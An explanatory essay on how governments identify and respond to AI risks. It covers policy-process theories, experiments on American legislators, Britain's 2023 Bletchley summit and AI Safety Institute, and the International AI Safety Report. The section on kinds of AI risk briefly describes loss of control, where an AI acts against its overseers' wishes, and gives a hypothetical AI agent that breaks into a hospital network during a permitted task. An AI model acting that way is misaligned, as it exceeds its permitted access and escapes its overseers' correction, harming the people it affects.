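# How governments identify, prioritise and respond to AI risks

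## How governments turn a risk into policy

Governments began to make policy on artificial intelligence (AI) regularly in the second half of the 2010s, treating it mostly as a source of economic growth and national strength and only partly as a danger. They can respond to the danger as they do to other hazards, by passing laws, issuing orders, funding research, testing products or setting up agencies. This can take days or years. In June 2026 the United States government issued an order against Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and include the models behind chatbots, until more than five years later.

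The difference is partly legal. A government can often act against a single product under powers it already has, whereas the EU had to create new powers over a whole market and get its member states and parliament to agree on them. But this legal difference does not explain why officials take up one worry within days and leave another for years. Political scientists studied that question long before anyone applied it to AI.

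### The policy cycle

Most students of policymaking first learn the policy cycle, a framework that divides the process into agenda-setting, formulation, adoption, implementation and evaluation. To see how it works, suppose a government wants to require companies to test, before releasing their most capable AI models, whether the models would help someone make a biological weapon, and to hand over the results.

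The first step is to get the risk onto the policy agenda, the short list of problems that officials are seriously working on at a given time. Most worries never reach it. Perry and Uuk (2019) apply research on policymaking to AI risk in their essay *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, and give some basic conditions for a problem to reach the agenda: the public or some group finds the situation intolerable, government can do something about it, and people generally accept that government should. The concern behind the testing rule might begin with biologists who find that a chatbot gives competent advice on growing a pathogen. It reaches the agenda when a minister or a committee chair decides to spend time on it that could have gone to floods, pandemics or other problems. Some governments compare hazards formally by scoring a reasonable worst-case scenario for each one, meaning a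 severe but plausible version of it.

In formulation, officials, advisers and lobbyists turn the concern into a text. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so the drafters have to define "most capable". Laws identify such models by the developer's revenue, by what the model can do or by a compute threshold, which is a number of training operations set in law. The drafters also have to decide how bad the harm must be. Many laws refer to catastrophic risk, a risk of mass death or very large damage, though each sets its own figures. Finally, the drafters have to decide who checks the tests. They could leave that to the company, give it to an AI safety or security institute (a government body that tests advanced models and advises ministers), or choose independent verification, in which an outside body that the state licenses or recognises checks the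 developer's safety practices.

Adoption is the formal approval of a measure, by a vote, a signature or a ministerial decision. A veto point is a stage at which a person or body can stop or reshape the measure. An American bill has to get past committees, two chambers and a president, and opponents can then challenge it in court. In a federal country, federal law can also displace state law, which is called preemption, so a state could adopt the testing rule and lose it later if Congress legislates.

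Then an agency has to carry out the rule. It hires people who can understand the test results, writes guidance and pursues companies that file late. Perry and Uuk cite research on implementation which found that success depends on capacity and will, and that money can buy capacity much more easily than will.

Evaluation means judging whether the rule worked, and for AI this may be the hardest stage. Officials can count the outputs, meaning what the government and the companies produce, which here are test reports. The outcome is what changes in the world, which here would be fewer people able to make a weapon. Officials may never be able to observe it, because an attack that nobody carried out leaves no record. Evaluation is also difficult because the officials who ran the programme have careers that depend on the verdict.

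The American political scientist Paul Sabatier (1991), in *Toward Better Theories of the Policy Process*, thought that this model had "outlived its usefulness", largely because it is not a causal theory. It names the stages the testing rule might be in but doesn't explain why the rule would move from one to the next or stop. Weible, Cairney and Yordy (2022), in *A Diamond in the Rough*, list the other standard complaints: the model yields no testable hypotheses, describes real policymaking inaccurately and gives too much weight to the people at the top. They also argue that it rests on a misreading of Harold Lasswell, who founded the field. Lasswell described seven functions that all governments perform in some fashion, from gathering information to ending a policy, and did not originally assume that they came in order. Later writers, and to some extent Lasswell himself, arranged them in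 a sequence.

The policy cycle is still used in teaching and government. Howlett (2016) attributes this partly to its simplicity and the range of tasks it covers. Wyatt, in *Policy cycle models*, grants that it oversimplifies but finds it useful to managers who have to organise the work. Both points seem fair. Sabatier is right that the stages do not explain why policies develop as they do, but they can still be a useful checklist. They distinguish a problem that officials have noticed from one for which they have drafted a text, and a law that has been adopted from one that an agency enforces. People who write about AI policy often blur these distinctions.

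### Three theories of policy change

The most popular alternative is the multiple streams framework, which John Kingdon set out in a 1984 book on American government and Nikolaos Zahariadis later developed. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe it as a theory for situations where people can think about the same problem in more than one way. In Zahariadis's example, which Perry and Uuk repeat, research can establish how AIDS spreads but not whether it is a health, educational, political or moral issue. The chatbot that advises on pathogens is ambiguous in the same way. Officials could treat it as a matter of export control, product safety, laboratory security or free speech, and each choice would involve a different ministry.

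Kingdon divided the activity around government into three largely independent streams. The problem stream consists of the conditions competing for officials' attention, which they learn about from statistics, the record of earlier policies and focusing events, which are sudden, visible events that draw public and official attention to a problem. In the policy stream, specialists work on solutions, discarding those that are technically unworkable, too expensive or offensive to prevailing values. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. When a recognised problem, an available solution and favourable politics coincide, a policy window opens, usually briefly. It must then be used by a policy entrepreneur, a person or group that invests effort in attaching a preferred solution to a problem. Hemesath (2025), in *The Role of Uncertainty in the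 Policy Process*, distinguishes two ways of doing so: the entrepreneur may bring a finished solution to something that already worries officials, or may start with a favourite proposal and use a political moment, such as a change of government, to sell it.

Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that most policy windows close before anyone has used them. Attention moves on too quickly for officials to work out a response from scratch, so the solution may have to exist before the problem becomes urgent. This implies that after an AI incident, a government will tend to adopt a proposal that already exists, whether or not it fits the incident well, and that a group with no text ready will lose to one with a worse idea and a complete draft. Perry and Uuk add that if only a state can solve certain problems, such as an arms race between countries, each window is a chance to solve them, and there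 may not be many. Their example of a lost chance is Bill Clinton's health reform, a priority of his 1992 campaign, whose failure closed the window.

In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) used Kingdon's framework to code 63 strategic documents on AI that the US federal government published or collected between 2016 and 2020. The documents often mentioned ethics in their general statements, but the events and statistics they cited as reasons for action were overwhelmingly about economic gain and competition with other countries. Most of the concrete proposals concerned research money, military uses, access to data and a skilled workforce. Even "trustworthy AI" often appeared as a way to get consumers to adopt the technology. Schiff tentatively suggests that proposals on privacy got further because they looked technically feasible, while proposals on inequality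 ran against accepted values. This fits Kingdon's account of how solutions survive. However, the documents date from before the public had much contact with chatbots, and strategy papers are a more reliable record of what a government wished to publish than of what it was prepared to do.

The framework is popular but often applied loosely. DeLeo and his co-authors counted 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that set out to apply it, and they accept the criticism that researchers define and measure its concepts inconsistently. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, found that most applications engage only superficially with wider theory, which they blamed on the framework's intuitive appeal and low barrier to entry. The danger is that whenever a law passes, one can say in hindsight that a window had been open. The claim about ready-made solutions is better, because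 one can check whether the text existed before the event.

Sabatier's own alternative, the advocacy coalition framework, focuses on groups. In *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*, Sabatier and Weible assume that specialists make most policy within a policy subsystem, which consists of the officials, legislators' staff, lobbyists, researchers and reporters who follow one subject. Those who share policy beliefs and coordinate over years form an advocacy coalition. A coalition can include people from agencies, companies and campaign groups, and need not have a name or an office.

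Later versions of the framework sort beliefs into three levels. Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how far to trust the state or how to weigh liberty against equality. Policy core beliefs apply those values to a subject. On AI, for example, some people believe a company should have to show that a powerful model is safe before selling it, while others believe government should wait until harm occurs. Secondary beliefs concern procedure and detail, such as whether a compute threshold is too low. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) describe how people filter what they see and hear through these beliefs, which makes them prone to the "devil shift", a tendency to think opponents more wicked and more powerful than they are.

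Evidence should therefore mostly change minds about details. A new test result may persuade both sides to move a threshold without convincing either that the other was right about regulation. In Sabatier's account, large changes usually need a shock from outside the subsystem, such as an election or an economic crisis, that makes a different coalition dominant. He also thought that a fair test of any policy takes a decade or more, and that a single piece of research rarely decides anything important, because findings change how officials see a problem slowly, as they accumulate.

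This theory is hard to apply to AI. Perry and Uuk observed in 2019 that parts of AI risk policy had no established coalitions yet, which would leave alliances looser and more open to influence than in an older field like air pollution. Sabatier himself reported the complaint that the framework focuses on what people believe and neglects what they stand to gain. This matters for AI because a company that warns that a safety law would drive research abroad may believe it or may be protecting its share price, and legislators need to respond differently in each case. Perry and Uuk feared that companies would protect their interests by casting doubt on the dangers of very advanced AI, as tobacco companies had done with the link between smoking and cancer.

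Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the third theory, punctuated equilibrium, in the early 1990s. They noticed that policy on most subjects barely changes for years and then changes a great deal at once. They argued that legislators and presidents can deal with only a few subjects at a time, so they leave the rest to specialists, who share an understanding of the subject and make small adjustments. Occasionally an event or a campaign changes that understanding, and outsiders who are not bound by what the specialists agreed take up the subject.

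Institutions make the pattern of long stability and sudden change more extreme. *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* (True, Jones and Baumgartner) uses the word "friction" for the obstacles that institutions put between the public's priorities and what the government does, such as rules that make it hard to act. High friction holds change back when pressure is moderate, and when pressure finally overcomes it the change is large. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) examined several decades of government activity in the United States, Belgium and Denmark, and found that in each country friction was greater at later stages of the policy cycle. One would therefore expect hearings and speeches on AI to follow events fairly closely, while statutes and budgets change little for a long time and then change sharply. The theory doesn't predict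 when that change will come or whether it will favour safety.

These accounts are mostly compatible, but they emphasise different evidence. If the testing rule became law six months after a serious incident, a follower of Kingdon would look for the earlier draft and the person who took it to the minister. Sabatier would ask whether an election had recently put another coalition in charge, and would suspect that the incident got too much credit. Baumgartner and Jones would look for warnings that officials had received and ignored in the preceding years.

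### Perry and Uuk on the politics of AI risk

Perry and Uuk wrote to address a gap they saw in research on AI governance. There were many proposals, from a worldwide ban on certain research to faster funding for it, but very little work on what would happen to a proposal once politicians and agencies took it up. The policymaking process often distorts a policy or turns it against its purpose. One of their examples is a limited AI system that would watch the world for attempts to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. They ask whether a legislature would pass such a proposal, whether the system would still do the same job afterwards, and whether it would be used only for its original purpose.

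One way to sort policies is by how directly they aim at AI risk, a scheme adapted from earlier work by Miles Brundage. Direct policies explicitly govern AI to reduce its dangers, such as rules for developers, funding for safety research and international agreements. Indirect policies affect AI without setting out to govern it, or deal with its consequences. For example, a strong privacy law would slow AI development by shrinking the supply of training data, and a basic income would soften the effects of unemployment. Relevant policies touch neither AI nor its effects but make good AI policy easier to produce, for example by changing legislative procedure so that law falls less far behind technology. The scheme is useful mainly because counting only laws with "AI" in the title misses much of what governments do about AI risk.

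Perry and Uuk take their other classification from the political scientist Theodore Lowi. Regulatory policies restrict or reward behaviour, as a seat-belt law does. Distributive policies spend general revenue on a project that benefits a particular group, such as a dam or a research grant. Redistributive policies shift wealth between large parts of society through taxes and welfare. Constituency policies change the government itself, for instance by creating an agency. Lowi claimed that the type of policy shapes the politics around it. Perry and Uuk apply this to two measures that someone worried about AI might want. A basic income is redistributive, so they expect a very public national dispute between those who would gain and those who would pay. Safety standards are regulatory, and since the general public seldom follows debates about regulation, they expect a contest among regulators,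 experts and business.

Sabatier thought that Lowi's argument had influenced political science more than any other work on public policy in the preceding two decades. He also recorded the objections that Lowi was vague about how the type of policy causes the behaviour and that real measures are hard to sort into types. Sabatier proposed looking at who bears the costs and who gets the benefits, and accepting that a single law can contain several types. A study of the 1972 Federal Water Pollution Control Act had found different politics around different parts of the law. An AI bill could easily combine a testing duty that companies resist, a research fund that universities support and a new office that existing agencies resent.

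Some policies attract what political scientists call publics, groups with more than a passing interest in an issue. Perry and Uuk suggested that AI risks gave people little incentive to form such groups because the problems seemed remote, costly, abstract or uncertain. This was reasonable in 2019. Their example of a focusing event for AI is AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, which caused a great deal of discussion, especially in China, but harmed nobody.

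A policy without a public can still pass, though, because a small number of officials and experts may be able to make it themselves. Combined with the point about regulation, this implies that a small circle would write the rules on AI safety, and that companies, which had the most at stake, would be well placed within it. The prediction also depends on the problem staying remote, and some AI risks were never remote.

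### Kinds of AI risk and their routes into government

A common division separates misuse, malfunction (with loss of control as its extreme case) and wider social harm.

Misuse means using a working AI system to do harm, such as committing fraud, attacking a computer network or making a weapon. Governments already have police forces, intelligence services and export-control offices to deal with people who do this. These bodies can raise a concern with a minister privately, without a public campaign, and they often have powers they can use immediately. The disadvantage is that outsiders may see very little of the evidence.

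A malfunction is a failure of the system itself, such as a car misreading a junction or a medical program recommending the wrong drug. Product regulators, courts and accident investigators handle these failures, and there is usually an injured person who can complain. In a loss of control, an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily correct or stop it. Most governments have had no office responsible for this risk. The companies that build the models and a small number of researchers hold much of the evidence, so officials tend to learn of the concern through expert warnings, a safety institute's tests or a company's own disclosure. Perry and Uuk's prediction fits this risk best.

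Wider social harm comes from many people using AI at once, often lawfully. It includes lost jobs, weaker privacy, large numbers of false images and too much power in a few firms. Trade unions, parents' groups and newspapers are already concerned with these problems. Officials learn of them from constituents and statistics, and ministries of labour, education and justice share responsibility for them. Although the harm is familiar, a government seldom faces a single moment when it has to act or a single company it can order to stop.

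Some writers call these social harms "systemic", but the EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean a large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models, including serious misuse and loss of control.

The categories also overlap in ways that matter to officials. If a criminal directs an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) to break into a hospital's network, that is misuse. If the agent breaks in while doing a permitted task, its operators have at least partly lost control of it. The hospital may be unable to tell which has happened, and for the first few days the government may not know whether to refer the case to the police or question the company that built the model.

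## An experiment on what gets legislators' attention

Most evidence about how problems reach the policy agenda comes from studying past government decisions. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested one part of the process with a field experiment on American state legislators. The two political scientists, who run a laboratory on AI governance at Purdue University, acted as policy entrepreneurs. In late 2021, they and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices and recorded which ones responded. They pre-registered the study, putting their plans on record before they had any results.

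Each office received one of six versions of the email. Some versions told a story about AI, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the control versions only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each of these three kinds came in two frames, one about economic and technological competition and the other about ethics. One story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Each office's version was chosen at random, so any consistent difference in response should come from the emails and not from the kind of legislator who received them.

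The emails also invited legislators to a webinar in December 2021. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked through to further material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the control email, and stories by 34 per cent. The ethical frame did as well as the economic one among both Republicans and Democrats. This surprised Schiff and Schiff, because policymakers had mostly discussed AI as a tool of innovation.

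These increases are relative to the control group, so 34 per cent does not mean that a third of the offices responded. For illustration, if each of the three kinds of email went to about 2,430 offices and 5 per cent of the control offices engaged, about 122 control offices would have engaged, compared with about 156 for expert information and 163 for stories. These counts would double if the control rate were 10 per cent, but in both cases most offices would have ignored the email.

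On the same assumptions, stories would have beaten expert information by seven offices out of nearly 5,000, a gap that chance could easily produce. A modest real difference is also possible, so the result is better evidence against a large advantage for expert information than evidence that the two work equally well. The control email was also rather dull, so part of the increase over it may only show that people would rather read about AI than about a think tank.

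Legislatures with more staff and money engaged more, and so did states that had not yet passed laws on AI. Schiff and Schiff did not assign these conditions at random, so these differences are weaker evidence than the comparison between emails. They do suggest that the legislatures with the least information are also the hardest to reach, which is a problem for anyone trying to inform legislators.

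The experiment took place about a year before the release of ChatGPT, when few state legislators had needed an opinion on AI. If inexperience made them curious, the same emails would probably attract less interest now. Neither frame was about loss of control or mass death, so the result does not show whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Other experiments have examined that question.

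### From a click to a vote

The person who clicks may be an aide rather than the legislator. Some state legislatures meet for only a month a year, while others have many full-time staff. In a well-staffed office, an aide probably sees a think tank's email first and decides whether the legislator hears about it. In a part-time legislature, the member may read it, or nobody may. Some of the extra engagement in the larger legislatures could therefore come from having staff to open the emails.

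A click shows that the message interested somebody enough to look further, but not that they read the fact sheet, agreed with it or told the legislator. An opponent of regulation might click to prepare a reply. Agreement is also harder to win than attention. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments, run with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, that measured legislators' public positions. Policy expertise had no detectable effect when it came from the lobbyists, but the same expertise did have an effect when it came from a member of the legislature's staff. An aide who read the think tank's email and repeated its contents to a legislator might therefore have had more influence than the think tank did.

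Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that narrative messages could reduce state legislators' support for early childcare policies. Advocates who choose stories about AI because they attract clicks might therefore reduce legislators' support for the policies they promote.

In an interview with the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, the political scientist Adam Zelizer described an experiment that measured something closer to a vote than a click. While working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature, he prepared briefings on 16 real bills. He then met about 75 legislators and briefed each on four of the bills, chosen at random, to see whether the information changed their positions. The same method would work for AI bills, but it is much more laborious than sending emails, which may be why researchers so often measure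 clicks instead.

### Whether the public leads Congress

Legislators also hear about AI from constituents and newspapers. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, examined whether public discussion of AI leads discussion among federal legislators. He collected about 4.9 million public Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, the 1,477 messages about AI that members of Congress sent in those years, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles.

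To measure frames, Schiff compiled lists of keywords for innovation, ethics and international competition. A message counted towards a frame if it contained at least one of that frame's keywords, and it could count towards more than one frame. This method can sort millions of messages, but it is crude. A message that mocks concern about bias could count towards the ethics frame just like one that expresses it.

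Schiff then compared the weekly totals, using models that allow for each series' own trend. In a week when public messages about AI rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a number usually varies, members of Congress sent about 1.5 more messages than their average of 6.7, an increase of 22 per cent. When messages from Congress showed a similar rise, public messages increased by only about 2 per cent. In a second model, which included the newspaper and the effect of earlier weeks, the public also led Congress.

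The result depended on the frame. When the public talked more about innovation, Congress did too, by about 20 per cent. For ethics, the estimated increase was 13 per cent, which Schiff could not statistically distinguish from zero. For competition, it was about 4 per cent.

Schiff offers two explanations for the result on ethics. Legislators may listen only to messages they already agree with, or the public may care more about the benefits of AI than about its ethical risks. There may also have been too little data to detect a real effect, since members of Congress sent only about two messages a week on the ethics of AI. The estimates for ethics and innovation are also fairly close. Schiff did not find public influence on ethics, but it seems safer not to conclude that there was none.

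Between 2017 and 2019, however, the ethical share of Congress's messages about AI rose from almost nothing to about half, while the public's rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8 per cent. The people using the hashtag can hardly have caused such a large change, which is a further reason to think that the push on ethics came from elsewhere. It may have come from newspapers, whose coverage also became more concerned with ethics, or from academics and campaign groups, which would fit Perry and Uuk's expectation that small groups of experts shape AI policy.

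The "public" here are people who chose to post about AI on Twitter, and they are probably keener on the technology than most voters. A news event could also have prompted both the public and Congress to post in the same week, without either influencing the other. Schiff therefore warns against treating the results as firm evidence of causation.

### Where the parties divided

Legislators in both parties can be interested in a subject and still divide along party lines over what to do about it. In December 2021 Schiff and Schiff sent a follow-up email inviting 7,355 state legislators to answer a questionnaire. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, report that 129 offices in 44 states replied, a little under 2 per cent. Nobody from California or Texas took part. About 84 of the respondents were Republicans and 43 were Democrats, which overrepresents Republicans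 somewhat. The respondents were also probably more interested in AI than the legislators who did not reply.

About two thirds of respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between parties. When asked to choose, 73 per cent preferred the statement that AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern over the statement that they would not be too difficult to address.

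Democrats and Republicans disagreed about regulation and about particular uses of AI. Two thirds of the Democrats favoured formal regulation, compared with 38 per cent of the Republicans. Half of the Democrats thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 per cent of the Republicans, and there was a similar gap over autonomous weapons. About 30 per cent of each party thought the risks of driverless cars outweighed the benefits. The sample included just 43 Democrats, so only the larger differences deserve much confidence.

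Jacobson and her co-authors also studied how three states passed laws on AI between 2019 and 2022. One of them, Idaho, became the first state to regulate software that assesses the risk of releasing defendants before trial. The bill originally required proof that such tools were free of bias, and some legislators denied that racial bias was a problem. Its Republican sponsor then emphasised transparency. The amended bill dropped the bias requirement, gave the public access to information about the tools, and passed unanimously. The American Bail Coalition, a trade body for bail insurers, also helped the bill because insurers stood to lose business if courts used the software to release more people.

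A 2019 Illinois law required employers that used AI to assess video interviews to tell job applicants and get their consent. It passed with support from both parties. Two years later, an amendment required some of these employers to report applicants' race, and a small group of Republicans voted against it.

Colorado's 2021 law on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote, after insurers testified on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other. A year later, a state law restricting facial recognition won Republican votes, even though it was a stronger measure in some respects. Six academics supported the bill and only two witnesses opposed it. The bill covered schools as well as the police, so the debate was only partly the usual one about crime.

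Jacobson and her co-authors use the term "subsystem shopping" for attaching a new issue to whichever existing policy subsystem offers the best political prospects. The idea adds to Kingdon's account of policy entrepreneurs, who in these cases chose which debate to attach AI to as well as which solution to promote. But all four cases are enacted laws, so we can't tell from them how often the tactic fails. The agreement may also have been shallow. Republicans could accept a duty to notify people because it implicitly approved the use of AI and might prevent stricter rules, while Democrats could accept it as a first step towards those rules. Jacobson and her colleagues think there have been fewer opportunities for bipartisan agreement since 2022, as developers have organised their lobbying and the proposals have become more demanding.

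A questionnaire about each proposal separately also cannot show what legislators would give up to get it. A conjoint experiment can, because participants choose between packages whose features vary at random. Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2025 conference paper on a conjoint experiment about how legislators in South Korea's National Assembly want to govern AI.

### Political narratives and voters

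Legislators have more reason to act on AI if it wins them votes. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed, investigated why parties had given AI so little attention. The researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some respondents read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation, AI and jobs from a fictitious politician. The rest read no statement.

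Among participants who read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent were willing to sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The pessimistic statement raised the share wanting intervention by about 7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by about 3.

Willingness to sign a petition followed a different pattern, falling by 3 points after the optimistic statement and by 3.5 after the balanced one, with no significant change after the pessimistic one. The statements also tended to weaken people's existing views. Battiston and colleagues conclude that parties, which look for issues that divide voters and rouse their own side, had little to gain from campaigning on AI.

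That seems too strong for a party that wants to warn about job losses. The pessimistic statement increased demand for intervention and had no measurable effect on signatures. Support for taxing robots differed clearly between people who read the pessimistic statement and people who read the optimistic one. But all three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, and by similar amounts. A politician who warned about job losses might therefore convince people that something should be done without winning more support for redistribution or regulation than an optimist would.

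Nearly 43 per cent of the whole sample, about 4,900 people, said they would sign a petition, but only around 3 per cent, about 340, did so on the website. Having to wait until the end of the survey for the link may explain part of the gap. In a smaller follow-up survey a couple of months later, the researchers found no lasting effect of the statements on policy preferences. A real campaign might do better, since a party can repeat its message for months, whereas each respondent read three paragraphs once.

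## Britain, 2023: a summit and a safety institute

Voters gave parties little reason to campaign on AI, but in about eight months in 2023 the British government turned extreme AI risk from a marginal policy issue into a concern of the prime minister. It held the first international summit on AI safety and founded an institute to test advanced models. It did not pass a law on those models, and neither of the next two prime ministers had done so by early December 2026.

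Ministers had heard the warnings before. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), describes a House of Lords committee that considered superintelligent machines in 2018 and decided the real risks were "far more mundane". Boris Johnson asked the United Nations in 2019 whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", but no policy followed immediately. His government's National AI Strategy of 2021 mentioned catastrophic risks near the end, as a subject for future work. Throughout this period ministers preferred to let existing regulators control the uses of AI in their own sectors, and in July 2022 they asked those regulators to concentrate on high risks rather than hypothetical ones.

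### From the white paper to Bletchley

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The advances surprised even some experts (Cheung, 2024, *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*). On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A week later the British government published a white paper that kept to its existing approach. It set out five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, for existing regulators to apply. It proposed no new regulator and, at first, no legal duty to follow the principles.

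In April the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, another term for general-purpose models. Ministers wanted the taskforce to help Britain build and adopt these models as well as make them safe.

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. Their joint statement included "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. Six days later all three heads signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

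Sunak announced the summit in early June. That month he told an audience in London that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, and that the three companies had agreed to give the government early or priority access to their models for safety research. He then appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. Hogarth had published an essay in April calling for companies to slow the race towards "God-like AI". By the autumn the body was called the Frontier AI Taskforce, and safety had become its main work.

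In late October the government published a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, covering social harms, misuse and loss of control. In an accompanying paper, government scientists wrote that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems. Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute in a speech about a day later. He said Britain would not rush to regulate, because it was hard to write sensible laws for something nobody yet fully understood.

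The summit took place at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November. Ritchie and colleagues report that 27 countries attended, and describe the resulting Bletchley Declaration as the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. The signatories acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to cooperate, but took on no legal duties. A smaller group of governments, without China, also agreed with leading companies that states should help test new models before and after release, though the companies' participation was voluntary. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth still in charge.

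### Why a summit and a testing body

Kingdon's multiple streams framework explains part of this. In the problem stream, millions of people had tried a surprising product, and some of those who built such products were warning about them. That seems to have been enough to get officials' attention without a disaster, at least when the warnings came from people who could get a meeting with a prime minister.

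The policy entrepreneur is harder to identify. The company heads and the two non-profits helped to establish that there was a problem, but Sunak did not adopt the remedies that some of them favoured. The Future of Life Institute wanted a pause, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in May that governments should license the most capable models. Sunak is probably the best candidate, since he presented the summit and the institute as responses to the problem and spent his own time on both. Hogarth was an advocate who was given the means to carry out some of his proposals.

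Both of Sunak's solutions existed before the crisis. In 2018, the Lords committee had proposed a global summit on the ethical use of AI, to be held in London by the end of 2019. The taskforce had a budget before Sunak directed it towards safety. In this respect, the episode fits Kingdon's account. Nobody in government had a draft law on frontier models ready, and the white paper had just argued for patience. The EU had a draft, but British ministers had presented lighter regulation as a benefit of leaving the EU.

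The lack of a draft cannot be the whole explanation, though. Little can block a British government with a majority, and it can legislate within days in an emergency, so Sunak could have told officials to write a bill. One reason not to was uncertainty about what to require. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a debate about whether to create a frontier regulator soon or leave it to a later bill, because safety standards and the science of the risks were immature. Another reason was Britain's weak position. Ritchie and colleagues point out that it lacks America's direct influence over the industry, the EU's power over a large market and China's economic weight. A strict British law might have led companies to release their models elsewhere first. A summit and an institute carried less of that risk, and the prime minister could arrange both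 without a vote in Parliament.

Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, gives more weight to ideas. She argues that the release of the new models created a sense of crisis, and that Britain changed its approach because policymakers came to see AI as a threat to humanity's public interest. On this view, the ability to decide what the crisis is about is a form of power, and it can make the effects of digital technology better or worse.

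In July 2022 officials were steering regulators away from hypothetical risks, and sixteen months later the prime minister was hosting a summit about them. The crisis frame explains the speed of this change and Sunak's personal involvement fairly well. It explains the choice of measures less well, because someone who believes that AI threatens humanity could just as easily demand a ban. The change also had earlier roots. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* traces growing official recognition of AI risks back through the Johnson government. And the change was incomplete, since the white paper's approach still applied to most uses of AI and Britain still did not regulate the development of frontier models.

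### The critics and the defence

Just before the summit, more than 100 trade unions, rights groups and other organisations wrote to Sunak calling the summit a "missed opportunity". They said AI was already harming people, for example when an algorithm fired someone or unfairly profiled a loan applicant. The companies had a much larger part in the summit than the people affected did.

In *Governance fix?*, Ulnicane makes a wider version of this criticism, covering the summit and early work on generative AI by the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. She finds that governments treated AI mainly as a set of risks to manage, said little about what the technology should be for, and gave the public a small role in deciding.

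The companies' closeness to the process was a reasonable cause for concern. The firms whose heads advised Sunak in May also controlled access to the models. Extreme future risk can be a convenient subject for a company, because discussing what models may do in ten years need not affect the products it sells today.

Defenders replied that existing laws and regulators already dealt with discrimination, privacy and unfair competition, but nobody in government was responsible for the most capable models. They also thought the government had to cooperate with the companies, because officials could not examine an unreleased model without the developer's consent. Sunak said the companies should not "mark their own homework" and presented the institute as a check on them.

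The defence was stronger on expertise than on independence. In April 2024 many companies had still not given the institute access to their most advanced models before release, and a senior executive at Meta said they were waiting for Britain and the United States to agree on common procedures. Access later improved. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that the institute was the only body outside the United States to which Anthropic gave early access to its Mythos models. The British government could hardly have learned as much without such access. But companies could still refuse it, so the institute depended on their goodwill and had some reason to avoid offending them.

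The critics' case on present harms became stronger in February 2025, when the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's renamed the body the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime. This gave it a clearer job, and perhaps one that was easier to defend in Washington, but left regulators to deal with the harms raised in the 2023 letter without a comparable new institution to support them.

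### The International AI Safety Report and the later summits

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report, an idea that Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) credits to Britain. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had signed both warnings that spring, chairs it. An interim edition appeared in May 2024. The first full International AI Safety Report followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with short updates in between.

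About 100 experts contribute to the report. More than thirty governments have nominated members of its advisory panel, and British officials provide administrative support, but the writers decide the content themselves. They review the published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well the available safeguards work. They explain where experts disagree but do not recommend policies.

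The UN's climate panel is the best-known model for such work, and governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line. The AI report does not need this approval, so it can be written faster, and no single government can have an awkward finding toned down. But a government can more easily ignore a text it has not approved.

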